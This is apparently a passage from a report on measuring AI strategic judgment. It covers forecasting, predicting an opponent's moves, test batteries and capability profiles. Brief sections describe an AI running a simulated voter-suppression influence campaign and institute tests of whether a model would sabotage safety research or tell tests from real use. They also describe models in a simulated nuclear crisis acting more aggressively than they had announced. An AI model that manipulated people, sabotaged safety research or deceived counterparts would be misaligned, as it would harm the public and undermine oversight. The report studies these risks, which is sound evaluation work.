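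It takes many bets to judge a trader's skill from a trading record. Suppose a trader buys 50-cent contracts that have a 52% chance of paying out $1, for an average gain of 2 cents per contract, or 4% of the money staked. A tester would need about 4,900 independent bets to detect this advantage reliably, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for forecasting scores. The six models on Kalshi settled 700 positions in total, or about 117 each. With 117 bets at 50 cents, a tester could reliably detect only an advantage of at least about 13 cents per contract.

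Profit also depends on who else is trading. The LessWrong post *prediction market trading as an llm benchmark* points out that models on the same platform compete, which distorts comparisons of their profits. A system can improve its forecasts and still earn less than it did last year because its rivals have improved more. A tester should therefore compare profits only between systems that traded in the same markets over the same period.

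The competition is a limited test of adapting to opponents. A small trader faces an anonymous crowd, few of whom have any reason to study that trader's habits. In a simulation or replay, nobody reacts to the trader, which Arora and Malpani list as a limitation of their benchmark. An agent that trades well may still be easy to exploit in a long dispute with a single rival.

Trading is an even weaker test of an agent's ability to influence others. Leaving aside attempts to manipulate the market, a trader who expects a ceasefire to collapse can only sell contracts that pay out if it holds. A mediator with the same forecast could offer a guarantee, threaten to withdraw aid or promise to send observers, and would need the parties to believe her. No trading benchmark requires an agent to make a credible threat or keep a promise when it would benefit from breaking it.

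A tester who uses trading should record the agent's probability and the available prices before every decision, including decisions not to trade. The tester can then score the probabilities against the market, and can also run them through a fixed betting rule with the same budget, fees and offers to compare the result with what the agent earned. If the fixed rule earns 5% and the agent loses 10%, the agent's own choices of trades, stakes and timing lowered its return by 15 percentage points.

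## Scoring predictions of a counterpart's moves inside a game

In a game with a single counterpart, unlike on a prediction market, the counterpart can study the system and react to it. The tester can also use move prediction, which means asking the system before every turn how likely each of the counterpart's next moves is. If the system then loses, the tester can see whether it failed to foresee the counterpart's move or foresaw it and still chose badly.

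### How the test works

Each round has the same steps:

1. The system sees the rules, the payoffs and all earlier moves.
2. It states a probability for each move the counterpart could make next. The tester records these probabilities and hides them from the counterpart.
3. Both sides choose their moves at the same time.
4. The tester scores the probabilities with a proper rule such as the Brier score. The baseline is a simple tally of how often the counterpart has made each move so far.
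5. The tester compares the system's own move with the best response to the probabilities it stated, and with the best response to the counterpart's real probabilities.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Paper is the best response, averaging 0.4 points per round, while rock averages 0 and scissors −0.4. The table shows three systems that face this opponent, with Brier scores summed over the three moves.

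| System | Stated chances of rock, paper, scissors | Its own move | Expected Brier score | Average payoff | Loss from poor foresight | Loss from poor use of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 20, 20 | Rock | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 40, 30, 30 | Paper | 0.62 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20, 20, 60 | Rock | 0.88 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

System A predicts perfectly but earns nothing. System B's forecast is less accurate but good enough to identify the right move. System C also earns nothing, but it needs better predictions, while A needs to learn to act on the ones it has.

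The last two columns come from splitting the total loss. Let V(x) be the average payoff of move x against the opponent's real probabilities. If a is the move the system made, s the best response to its stated probabilities and r the best response to the real ones, then

V(r) − V(a) = [V(r) − V(s)] + [V(s) − V(a)].

The first bracket is the loss from forecasting poorly, and the second is the loss from acting poorly on the forecast. If the opponent is a program, the tester can read its real probabilities from the code. If the opponent is a person, the tester can still estimate the second bracket by calculating what s and a would each have earned against the moves the person made. By the sample-size formula used earlier, reliably detecting system A's loss of 0.4 would take about 71 rounds.

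The test needs opponents whose habits depend on what has happened in the game. The simple tally soon becomes as accurate as any forecast can be if the opponent always uses the same mix of moves. If the opponent plays an equilibrium mix, as in the two-pass game, several moves are equally good given a correct forecast, so the system cannot misuse the forecast.

A system may also have a good reason not to play its best response, since an unusual move can reveal how the opponent reacts. Yin, Wu and colleagues allow for this in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2026) by separating practice from the test. In one of their tasks, a model first plays practice games against an opponent with a hidden strategy, then plays for a score. The researchers report that score as a share of what the optimal strategy would earn.

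### People often ignore their own predictions

Economists have long used this method with people and call it belief elicitation. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games with three actions per player and state how likely the opponent was to choose each action. On average, participants failed to make the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with about two thirds for someone choosing at random. Participants seemed to think harder about the opponent's incentives when predicting than when choosing their own actions.

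Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games*, found that actions matched stated beliefs more often in ten other games of the same size. About two thirds of actions were best responses to those beliefs, so the rate seems to depend on the games.

Asking for a prediction might change how people play by making them think about the opponent. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* by having pairs play a two-action game 60 times. Play was much the same whether or not the researchers asked for predictions. The players' stated beliefs changed far more from round to round than a tally of past moves would, but they explained the players' choices better.

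### Asking a model for a prediction

Language models seem to be much more sensitive to being asked for a prediction. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used an inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. Models and people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapts to the employee's expectations. In one condition, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice first, and that prediction then determined the model's move.

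| Player | Points per round, ordinary prompt | Points per round, prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not tested |

All three models earned far more when they predicted first, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than a coin toss. The other two probably earned more because they became less predictable themselves. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in about 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%, and an employer that adapts can exploit an employee who nearly always shirks. A tester who saw only the payoffs might have concluded that all three models had become better at predicting.

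Because the prediction determined the move, this condition cannot show whether the models would have acted on their predictions unprompted. To test that, a tester should let the model choose its own move. The tester should also run the same games without asking for predictions, to see how much asking changes play.

Sohail and colleagues also had GPT-5 and people play rock-paper-scissors against programs at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, whereas people did worse. The researchers inferred from the moves that GPT-5 also identified its opponent's level more accurately than people did. But among both people and copies of GPT-5, players who adapted to the right level more often did not score clearly higher. Beliefs inferred from moves are also weaker evidence than stated beliefs, and the researchers found no dominant belief in almost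 half of the rounds.

### Opponents with and without a description

To predict a thoughtful opponent's moves, a player has to judge how many steps ahead the opponent thinks. In game theory's level-k reasoning, a level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) presents four games designed so that almost every level up to 10 has its own move, which reveals how many steps of reasoning the player used. In one game, each of two players asks for between 50 and 70 points and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for 1 less gets 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66 and so on.

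Four models played each game under two conditions. In one, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models made the move the researchers counted as correct, as a range across the four models.

| Game | Opponent described | Only past moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for points, two players | 49–91% | 81–91% |
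| Asking for points, five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every condition that included a description of the opponent. Its individual best responses were correct, but against opponents that reasoned more deeply it usually stopped one step too soon. When given only past moves, all four models did very badly in two of the games, so a model that reasons well about a described opponent may still be unable to work out what kind of opponent it faces. Negotiators have to work this out themselves because they aren't given a description of their rivals.

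Comparing the models' stated beliefs with their moves also showed that, against level-0 opponents, they often predicted the opponent's move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far when choosing their own.

Another apparent failure may not be one. Against the deepest opponents in the two-player game, the models again identified the opponent's level almost exactly. The answer that counted as correct was to ask for 50, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70. The researchers had added some randomness to the opponent's past moves. Under their formula, this opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time. Against an opponent that goes on playing this way, asking for 50 earns an average of

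50 + 0.76 × 24 ≈ 68.2,

while asking for 70 earns at least 70 every time. The models' answer was therefore better than the official one. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring a move by its average payoff against the opponent's real probabilities, instead of checking whether it matches a single correct answer.

### Watching a game without playing

A tester can have the model watch two other players instead of choosing moves itself. In Wang and Liu (2025), *Observer, Not Player*, three models watched 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and guessed which strategy from a list each player was using. OpenAI's o3 named both strategies correctly in 57.5% of rounds in one match and 41.5% in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 21.5% and 0%, and GPT-4o mini never did. When one of the players reacted to the other's recent moves, no model named both correctly in more than 1% of rounds. These models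 are well over a year old, so current ones may do better. But the results suggest that recognising a fixed habit is much easier than recognising a reaction, and recognising reactions is the skill that matters against an opponent who adapts.

Like ForecastBench-Sim, this setup measures forecasting alone, because the model cannot influence the game. Wang and Liu scored the forecasts by comparing the chances of a win, a draw and a loss implied by the model's guesses with the real chances. This can give a good score to a model that is wrong about one of the players. Someone who chooses at random wins, draws and loses a third of the time against anybody, so a model that identifies the random player can get these chances exactly right even if its guess about the other player is wrong. Scoring the probabilities the model assigns to each player's moves avoids this problem.

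### Does better prediction win more games?

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, measured both prediction and success in a game where players choose a number from 1 to 100 and the one closest to 80% of the average wins. Winning therefore depends on anticipating the others' choices. The researchers gave GPT-4o a procedure for building an explicit model of how its opponents decide, adding its parts one at a time.

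| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With a fixed diagram linking what the opponent sees to what it does | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With guesses about the opponent's reasoning added | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With unreliable guesses removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With examples of earlier correct predictions added | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Win rates rose as errors fell, but not in proportion. The first addition cut the error by 12.6 points and raised the win rate by 0.15, while the second cut the error by only 3.3 points and raised the win rate by 0.32. A small improvement can matter a lot in a game that only the closest guess wins. Thinking about the opponent's reasoning may also have helped the model choose its own number. Testing this would require comparing each choice with the model's stated prediction.

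*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to predict its counterpart. After each turn, the training compared the model's statements with the counterpart's intentions, its expectations of what the model would do, and its next move. The model earned rewards for close matches as well as for winning. Its score when moving first rose from 65 to 91 out of 100 at noughts and crosses against a search program, and from 71 to 94 at a simple form of poker. In a cooperative card game, its score rose from 58 to 80.

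The card game provides the best evidence that the predictions mattered. The model did no better than the baselines when the researchers kept the same prompts but removed the reward for predicting well. This suggests that learning to predict a counterpart can improve decisions. However, only one of the three comparisons concerned an observable move, and the other two relied on a language model to judge how similar two statements were.

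### When predicting the next move is not enough

In some games, the best choice depends on how the counterpart will react later, so a player should predict that reaction rather than the next move. The earlier example of two armies and a ceasefire was such a game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. In the version used in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

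One classic program, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose each match has a 10% chance of ending after every round, up to 30 rounds. A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns about 29 points per match on average, and one who always defects earns about 14. If the chance of ending is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3. In both cases, the correct prediction for the first round is that tit-for-tat will cooperate, but the better plan is different. In such games, the tester should ask for two forecasts, one of the counterpart's move if the system cooperates and one of its move if the system defects.

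Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and classic programs, and collected almost 32,000 decisions with the models' written reasons. The models often discussed how long the match was likely to last and guessed which strategy they were facing. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. The researchers conclude that the models' reasoning drove their choices. But the models didn't give probabilities for each move, so nobody can measure how accurate their predictions were.

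One of the classic programs would make a good baseline for a scored version. It keeps a probability for each of four simple strategies its opponent might be using, updates the probabilities after every move, and plays the best response to the most likely strategy. A model that predicts or plays worse than this program has gained little from its general knowledge of how people and machines behave.

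### Forecasting a rival in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) applied move prediction to a setting closer to real strategy. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action and stated its confidence, announced an intended action, and then chose its real action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that Payne placed on a hidden scale from complete surrender (−95) to full nuclear war (1,000).

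| Model | Average forecast error | Average bias (positive means the rival was more aggressive than forecast) | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% | 4 of 12 |

The better forecasters won more games, but three models are too few to establish a link. The averages also don't show when the errors happened, so testers should report accuracy separately for the turns that decide a game. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, partly because its rivals expected the restraint to continue. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and forecast that GPT-5.2 would make a demonstration of nuclear force. GPT-5.2 instead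 threatened a full nuclear strike and won. The deadline was part of the scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference between games with and without one.

In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat. Because the forecast named only the most likely action, it didn't show this doubt. If Gemini had given a probability for each option, it could have put, say, 20% on a strike, and a tester could have scored whether that was high enough.

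An average error of 85 points is also hard to judge without a baseline. A rival often does much the same thing two turns in a row, so the natural baseline is a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last action. Accidents complicate scoring too, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Testers should score forecasts against the action the rival chose, since understanding the rival doesn't help predict accidents.

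Judging whether the models used their predictions well is harder still, because a tester can identify a best response only after deciding what each result is worth, and the payoffs in this simulation were not explicit enough for that. For example, GPT-5.2 once wrote that Claude would probably see restraint as weakness, and then held back anyway. It may have predicted well and played the wrong move, like system A, or it may have made the right move for its own aims. It had also written that it wanted to avoid the use of nuclear weapons, and for a player with that aim, losing territory may be better than escalating.

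The best-known earlier system built around move prediction is Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Cao and colleagues describe it as an early combination of a language model and strategic reasoning. Cicero predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, used those predictions to choose its own moves, and wrote messages that fitted its plan. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average. That score reflects its predictions, planning and messages together, so it does not show how good Cicero was at any one of them.

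### Fresh moves in familiar games

Predicting moves is as resistant to leakage as live forecasting, and the tester gets the answers within seconds. But decades of published experiments report how people play rock-paper-scissors, the prisoner's dilemma and the standard guessing games, so a model can score well on these games by repeating what it has read.

Changing a game's payoffs is a good check on whether a model is relying on recall of a familiar game. Zhang and Sarkar cite Nie and colleagues (2026), who found that models did much worse when randomly generated payoffs replaced well-known games. They also cite Georgousis and colleagues (2026), who found that models kept playing the textbook strategy after changed payoffs had made it wrong. Renaming the moves is a weaker check because a model can still recognise the game from its rules, though it does remove the model's bias towards particular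 words. Sohail and colleagues did this by replacing rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z.

A model may also predict well because its counterpart is a copy of itself. It can then base its forecast on what it would do in the other's position, but this shortcut fails against a counterpart that reasons differently. Payne found signs of this failure when GPT-5.2 faced Claude, which often acted more aggressively than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, although Claude's written reasoning showed that it was deliberate. Testers should therefore use several kinds of counterpart, including programs, models from other developers and people, and report the accuracy for each. They can also ask the model what it would do in the counterpart's place and use the answer as another baseline. If the model's forecasts are no more accurate than that baseline, it has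 probably learned nothing about this opponent.

Finally, a stated prediction may not be the one behind the move, because a model can settle on a move first and then state a prediction that justifies it. This is hard to rule out with people, but a tester can run two copies of a model from the same point in the game and ask one only for a prediction and the other only for a move, so that neither answer can influence the other. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat this many times and compare the average prediction with how often the model chose each move.

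## Combining forecasting with interactive tests in one assessment

Each test described so far covers only part of strategic judgment. To judge the whole ability, an assessor needs a set of tests, or battery, and a way to interpret the results together.

### What to put in the battery

| Test | Part of strategic judgment | How clean it is | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live forecasts on strategic questions | Anticipation | Outcomes cannot leak, but a system can copy market prices | Three months or more | Writing questions and paying human forecasters |
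| Causal forecasts in a simulated world | Anticipation of what an action would change | New worlds cannot leak, but they are much simpler than real politics | Days | Running the simulation and the models |
| Move prediction | Anticipation of one opponent, and whether the system acts on it | Every move is new, but the game may be familiar | Hours with programs, weeks with people | Model fees and payments to players |
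| Repeated play of newly generated games | Choice of action and adaptation | The model cannot have seen the games, but its score depends on the opponents | Days | Thousands of matches |
| Negotiation with people | Influence | The result also depends on who takes part | Weeks | Payments to participants |

The times are rough estimates for an assessor who already has the software. An assessor can leave out the last test, but then has no evidence about influence on people.

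Live forecasts take the longest, so they should start first. The assessor can avoid writing questions by entering Metaculus tournaments, which are open to anyone. The main one has $50,000 in prizes and repeats every four months, and a smaller one with $1,000 in prizes runs every two weeks. Even a four-month tournament does not reliably distinguish systems of similar skill. In the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, the confidence intervals of the top ten systems averaged about 8.5 points wide, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, while the leaders' average scores ranged only from 13.2 to 18.9.

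Simulations are quicker. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on Freeciv, the strategy game that Lee and colleagues also used. In total, the evaluations took about 3,600 GPU hours for the open models and $2,500 in fees for the closed ones, which were tested on only a tenth of the questions to save money.

Every test has to use the same model version, tools and thinking budget. If an agent with news search makes the forecasts and the bare model plays the games, the scores are for two different systems. The assessor should also choose the tests and baselines before seeing any results, so that nobody can drop a test because the system did badly on it.

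### GENSTRAT's generated games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player betting games, because models may know existing games from their training data. In one game, each player gets ten chips and three cards from a deck of eight. Between the betting rounds, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip.

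Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 such games. GPT-6 Astra rated highest, at 0.72 chips per game above the average model, but its lead over the next three could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B was last, at 2.56 chips below average. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large as on all 50, or 1.35 times after adjusting for the size of the stakes. Assessors can therefore generate harder games to keep the test useful as models improve.

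GENSTRAT is a good test of choosing actions but hardly tests adaptation, because each match is a single deal and the models remember nothing from earlier matches. An experiment with programmed opponents suggests how to test adaptation as well. On five games, the researchers scored models from 0% for the worst possible reply to the opponent's program to 100% for the best. GPT-5.4 scored about 100% when it could read the program's strategy and 81% when it could not.

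An assessor could have a model play against the same hidden program 50 times, with a memory of each deal. If the model's score rose from 81% to 95%, it would have closed about three quarters of the gap to 100%. The assessor should then switch the program to another strategy and measure whether the model detects the change and how much it loses before then.

### When a second test adds information

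A second test is worth its cost if it improves the prediction of some real-world result, which psychologists call the criterion. Suppose two tests correlate with the criterion at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at ρ. Together they explain this share of the variation in the criterion:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ρ) / (1 − ρ²).

In an invented example where each test correlates at 0.5 with the criterion, one test alone explains 25% of the variance in the criterion. Two tests together explain 36% if they correlate with each other at 0.4, but only 26% if they correlate at 0.9. A weaker test can add more than a near-duplicate of the first one. A test that correlates at only 0.3 with the criterion, and not at all with the first test, raises the share from 25% to 34%.

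A low correlation between two tests does not by itself show that each adds information. A test that assigned scores at random would be unrelated to every other test and would add nothing. Lee and colleagues' simulated forecasts correlated at 0.43 with ForecastBench scores, which leaves room for new information, but noise in either test could also explain why the correlation is not higher.

Most studies include too few systems to show that a second test helps. In the example, a study would need about 50 systems to detect the rise from 25% to 36%, and about 440 to detect the rise from 25% to 26%.

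Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether their games add anything to a measure of general ability. They had ten models play six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The models' ranking on the original 50 games correlated at 0.95 with their ranking on the new ones. The correlation was still 0.90 after the researchers controlled for the models' standing on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. With so few models, the 95% interval for that second figure runs from 0.34 to 1.00. This is good evidence that the games measure something the leaderboard misses, but the researchers did not control for a forecasting score, so it does not show that the games add to one.

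CivWorldBench addresses that question more directly. Li and colleagues had one fixed model play Freeciv with forecasts and advice from four advisers, one of them a copy of the same model. They measured how much each adviser's plans raised the game score compared with plans the player had revised alone. They had also tested the advisers on ordinary forecasts, causal forecasts, and inferring hidden facts, such as which civilisations are aggressive. On these three tests, 100% is the estimated best possible score.

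| Adviser | Change in game score | Hidden facts | Ordinary forecasts | Causal forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.40 | 26.0% | 29.7% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.28 | 19.7% | 33.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.19 | 12.3% | 24.1% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | 2.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% |

Kimi K3 was the best forecaster but gave the worst advice. Across the four advisers, the change in game score correlates at −0.23 with ordinary forecasting, 0.16 with causal forecasting and 0.98 with inferring hidden facts. Four advisers are far too few to trust any of these figures, but the table does show that a better forecaster is not always a better adviser. It also suggests adding a test of what a system can infer about the other players.

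In one of Claude's successes, such an inference helped save two cities. The player had treated a possible loss of cities as certain. Claude corrected this and advised spending the remaining gold on one fortified defender.

### What could serve as the criterion

There is no agreed real-world measure of strategic success, so the example uses invented correlations of 0.5. Both research groups used additional games as their criterion. This takes little time or money, but a system that is good at one set of games from an engine may be good at another set for reasons that don't matter outside that engine.

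Profit from running a real business would be more convincing. Anthropic tried this in Project Vend, where a model ran a small shop. But one shop's profit depends heavily on luck and location, and comparing many systems would take many shops. Expert ratings of a system's decisions are easier to collect, but the earlier experiments on conflicts give little reason to trust experts' judgment of what an opponent will do.

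The best compromise is probably a large number of paid negotiations between the system and people, with the assessor setting in advance what each possible agreement is worth to each side. This makes the result objective and still lets the other side react. Each person should negotiate with the same system several times, since a trick that works once may lose the system the next deal.

### Combining the scores

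Suppose system A scores 0.9 on forecasting and 0.3 on action, and system B scores 0.6 on both.

| System | Forecasting | Action | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

With an ordinary mean, a high score on the forecasting test can fully offset a low score on the interactive test, and vice versa. The geometric mean (for two scores, the square root of their product) allows less offsetting, and using the lowest score allows none. The geometric mean or the lowest score makes more sense for a system that has to forecast and act alone, because a good forecast helps little if the system then makes the wrong move.

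All these rules depend on where zero is set on each scale. CivWorldBench averages its tests into one index, which includes a measure of how well a model predicts the size of an action's effect. On this measure, always predicting no effect scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1. Li and colleagues set the bottom of the scale at −1 and the top at 0.39, their estimate of the best achievable score. In the main setting, always predicting no effect would therefore receive 72% of the available credit, more than any of the eleven models did. Some models also did worse than the baseline on other components, so setting zero at the baseline would give them negative scores, for which a geometric mean has no sensible meaning.

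An index can also hide an important weakness. Kimi K3 ranks third of the eleven models on CivWorldBench's index, although its advice made the player's results worse. An index is good enough for tracking whether new models are improving overall, if the weights given to its component scores are public and stay the same. Anyone choosing a system for a particular use is better off with a profile, which lists each score separately with its margin of error. The exporter in the earlier example, who only wants to know what the central bank will do, can ignore the action score and choose system A.

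Buyers and risk assessors may read the same profile differently. A company that wants an agent to negotiate alone should prefer B, but a risk assessor may worry more about A, because someone could use its forecasts and supply the missing skill personally or with another model. If an action score has a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.65, the buyer should plan around the lower figure to avoid overestimating the model's ability, and the risk assessor around the higher one to avoid underestimating it. The buyer should test the version on sale. The risk assessor should also test a version that its developer has not trained to refuse harmful tasks, since refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

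### What developers and evaluators do now

System cards are reports that developers publish with new models. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes dozens of tests but no forecasting benchmark. The closest thing to a strategic test in its risk sections is a simulated influence campaign. A version of the model with reduced training against harmful requests ran social media accounts for several simulated weeks. In one scenario, its goal was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. The simulation banned some accounts and limited posting, so the model had to adapt.

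It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because the model was close to the maximum score and Claude simulated the targets in place of real people. These are fair reasons to leave open whether the model can manipulate people on that scale, and Anthropic is developing a more realistic test.

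Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes an interactive business test, Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, including negotiating with suppliers by email. Fable 5 finished with $5,680 at its best-performing effort setting, slightly less than the older Opus 4.8's $5,787. Anthropic describes the benchmark as requiring "strategic planning" but lists it with professional skills, not risks.

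The same card summarises tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute examined whether the model would sabotage safety research or refuse to help with it, and whether it could tell tests from real use. These tests concern how the model tends to behave, not its strategic skill. Other developers and institutes may do more.

The risk dashboard TakeOverBench uses forecasting as a measure of political strategy. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* explains that PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched the dashboard to track nine dangerous capabilities, including this one. Its *Political strategy* page uses ForecastBench scores and acknowledges that they do not measure political strategy directly. The dashboard uses them instead of results from a game called Welfare Diplomacy because nobody knows how well the game corresponds to real politics.

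That objection to the game is reasonable, but the forecasting scores on the TakeOverBench page are more basically flawed because most of GPT-4.5's "political strategy" score comes from the crowd's forecast. The model scores 21% when its prompt includes that forecast and 6% when it does not. TakeOverBench uses its data better when it links each takeover scenario to the capabilities it would require. In practice, this is a capability profile, and generated games with repeated play would be a better source for its strategy entry.

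### A model report

This example uses an invented system, Tern, and invented results. A manufacturer wants to know whether Tern can negotiate supply contracts without supervision. The assessor fixed the version, tools and tests in advance.

| Test | Result | What it allows the assessor to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Live forecasts: 120 strategic questions about 40 separate events, without market prices | Brier score 0.155, compared with 0.190 for base rates and 0.150 for professionals (95% interval for the gap to professionals: −0.015 to 0.025) | Tern anticipates decisions better than base rates do. It may be level with professionals, but a small gap in either direction is possible. |
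| Causal forecasts: 300 changes in a simulated world | Right direction in 71% of cases, but the sizes were worse than always predicting no effect | Tern can often tell which way an action will push events. Nobody should rely on its estimate of how far. |
| Move prediction: 500 rounds | Brier score 0.54, compared with 0.60 for a tally of past moves. Tern lost 0.15 points per round by not acting on its own predictions. | Tern learns opponents' habits but wastes part of what it learns. |
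| Repeated play: 40 new games | 88% of the best possible result against fixed opponents, falling to 60% after they changed strategy, with no recovery in 50 deals | Tern chooses well in stable conditions. An opponent who changes tactics can exploit it. |
| Negotiation with people | Not tested | Nothing about influence |

The report gives no overall score, because an average would hide the failure against opponents who change.

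The manufacturer can use Tern to warn buyers when a supplier is likely to miss a delivery or raise prices. Tern should not negotiate alone with regular suppliers, because they would have time to learn its habits.

A risk assessor can conclude that Tern's forecasts could help a person who makes the strategic decisions. The weak result in repeated play does not rule out dangerous skill, because better prompts or software might improve that result, and the assessor has no evidence yet on whether Tern can manipulate people.
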